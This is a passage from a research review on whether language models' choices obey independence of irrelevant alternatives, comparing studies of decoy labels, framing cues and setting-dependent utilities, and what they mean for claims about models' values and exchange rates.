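The largest test of IIA in a language model is about classifying texts, not about values. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. One of the tasks was to identify what a bank's customer wanted, based on a short message. For each message, they measured the odds of the right label against the strongest wrong one, then added a third label.

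Every kind of added label shifted the odds, even an unrelated one that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. In the two main datasets, the log odds typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from random variation between identical calls. The shift was larger for longer lists, reaching about 1 with 255 options.

When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong label, Jev's probability for the right label fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 per cent, whereas the logit rule predicts a fall to about 49. The paraphrase took its share mostly from the label it copied, just as a red bus should take riders mostly from an otherwise identical blue bus.

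Rajput and colleagues also tested a model that scores each option separately. By design, its odds barely moved, but a paraphrase of the wrong label took a large share from the right one. Satisfying IIA is therefore not always an advantage, because a model must compare options to recognise duplicates. A small Qwen model that read the whole list in its prompt was less stable than Jev, with typical shifts of 0.70 to 1.10.

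Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed the influence of the list, but it also made the highest-scoring label correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Someone studying a model's values could also ask about each outcome separately, but without right answers to check against, they could not tell whether the separate answers or the choices from a list were a better guide to those values.

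### Effects of wording and setting

Other studies also report that models' choices depend on context, but in those studies "context" is the wording of a question or the task around it. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) always offered a standard and a premium product, so they didn't test the effect of a third option. Before each choice, they gave cues that presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter. For example, the buyer might be browsing a specialist page with staff picks or a comparison page sorted by price.

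All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a cue about pleasure than after a practical one, on average more than twice as often. People respond in the same direction. The researchers tested a theory that such cues make people care more about quality and less about price. They could check this in ten of the models with five kinds of cue, and found both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. In 12 per cent, both changes were the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers took the human pattern from theory and earlier studies, not from people who answered the same questions.

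Neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the influence of the cues. The two largest of four Qwen models were less sensitive to them than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Reasoning before answering made two of the Qwen models more sensitive. This sensitivity may be reasonable, since the model may be able to infer from a cue what the buyer wants, just as a diner can infer something about the kitchen from seeing frogs' legs on the menu. But an observer who fitted one weight for price and one for quality to all the choices would miss the cues' influence.

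In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also used only pairs of options and varied the setting. Five models compared 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving money or preventing an AI's shutdown, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

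The overall rankings were similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. Exchange rates were less stable, and for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. In a related experiment on how one of the models ranked countries, changing the setting had a much larger effect than paraphrasing the question or changing the randomness of the answers.

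*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices between two options in specific scenarios, and found that small changes to a prompt often reversed the choice. But some of those changes altered the stakes. In one scenario, a car can swerve to save five pedestrians, but swerving would hit one other person in the first version and two in the second. A model could reasonably choose differently in the two versions.

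### Utilities fitted to pairs

Trhlik and colleagues adapted their method from Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utilities to 23 models' choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Asking about two outcomes at a time keeps decoys out of each question, but other outcomes still enter the analysis because the researchers fit one set of utilities to all the pairs together.

Third options matter if a single ranking does not describe the model well. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, find that models often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They explain such cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings. Such a model resembles a pool of annotators whose choices are used to train a reward model, so adding outcomes could reverse the fitted order of two existing ones even if the model's choices between those two stayed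 the same.

Choices between pairs also don't show what a model would choose from a larger set. No published study appears to have tested whether utilities fitted to pairs of broad outcomes, such as lives saved or money received, predict a model's choices among three or more. Buchanan and Foster's experiment tests this directly, but only for financial risk. If models chose among other outcomes as they do among portfolios, a shift as large as GPT-4o's could reverse an 80–20 preference but not a 90–10 one.

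Claims about exchange rates are therefore less reliable than claims about the order of preferences. The claim that a model values one life as much as a certain sum of money depends on the strength of its preferences, which the third portfolio changed most. Researchers could test such a claim by adding a third outcome to each question, varying it, and checking whether the exchange rate stays the same.
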